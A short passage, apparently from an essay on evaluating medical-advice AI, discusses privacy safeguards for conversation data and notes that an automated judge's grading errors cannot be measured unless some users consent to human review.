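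Researchers working with medical conversations already take privacy precautions. Jang and colleagues used hospital records with identifying details removed, and sent them to OpenAI's models only under an arrangement that prevented OpenAI from keeping them. Chen and colleagues used models small enough to run on local computers. An assistant could similarly grade the user's restatement during the conversation, then keep only the type of advice, the language and the result.

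But nobody could discover from those records that the judge had misread a correct answer. To measure such errors, the developer needs some users to let people read their conversations. Users with the most private problems will probably refuse most often, so the developer will know least about how well the check works for them.
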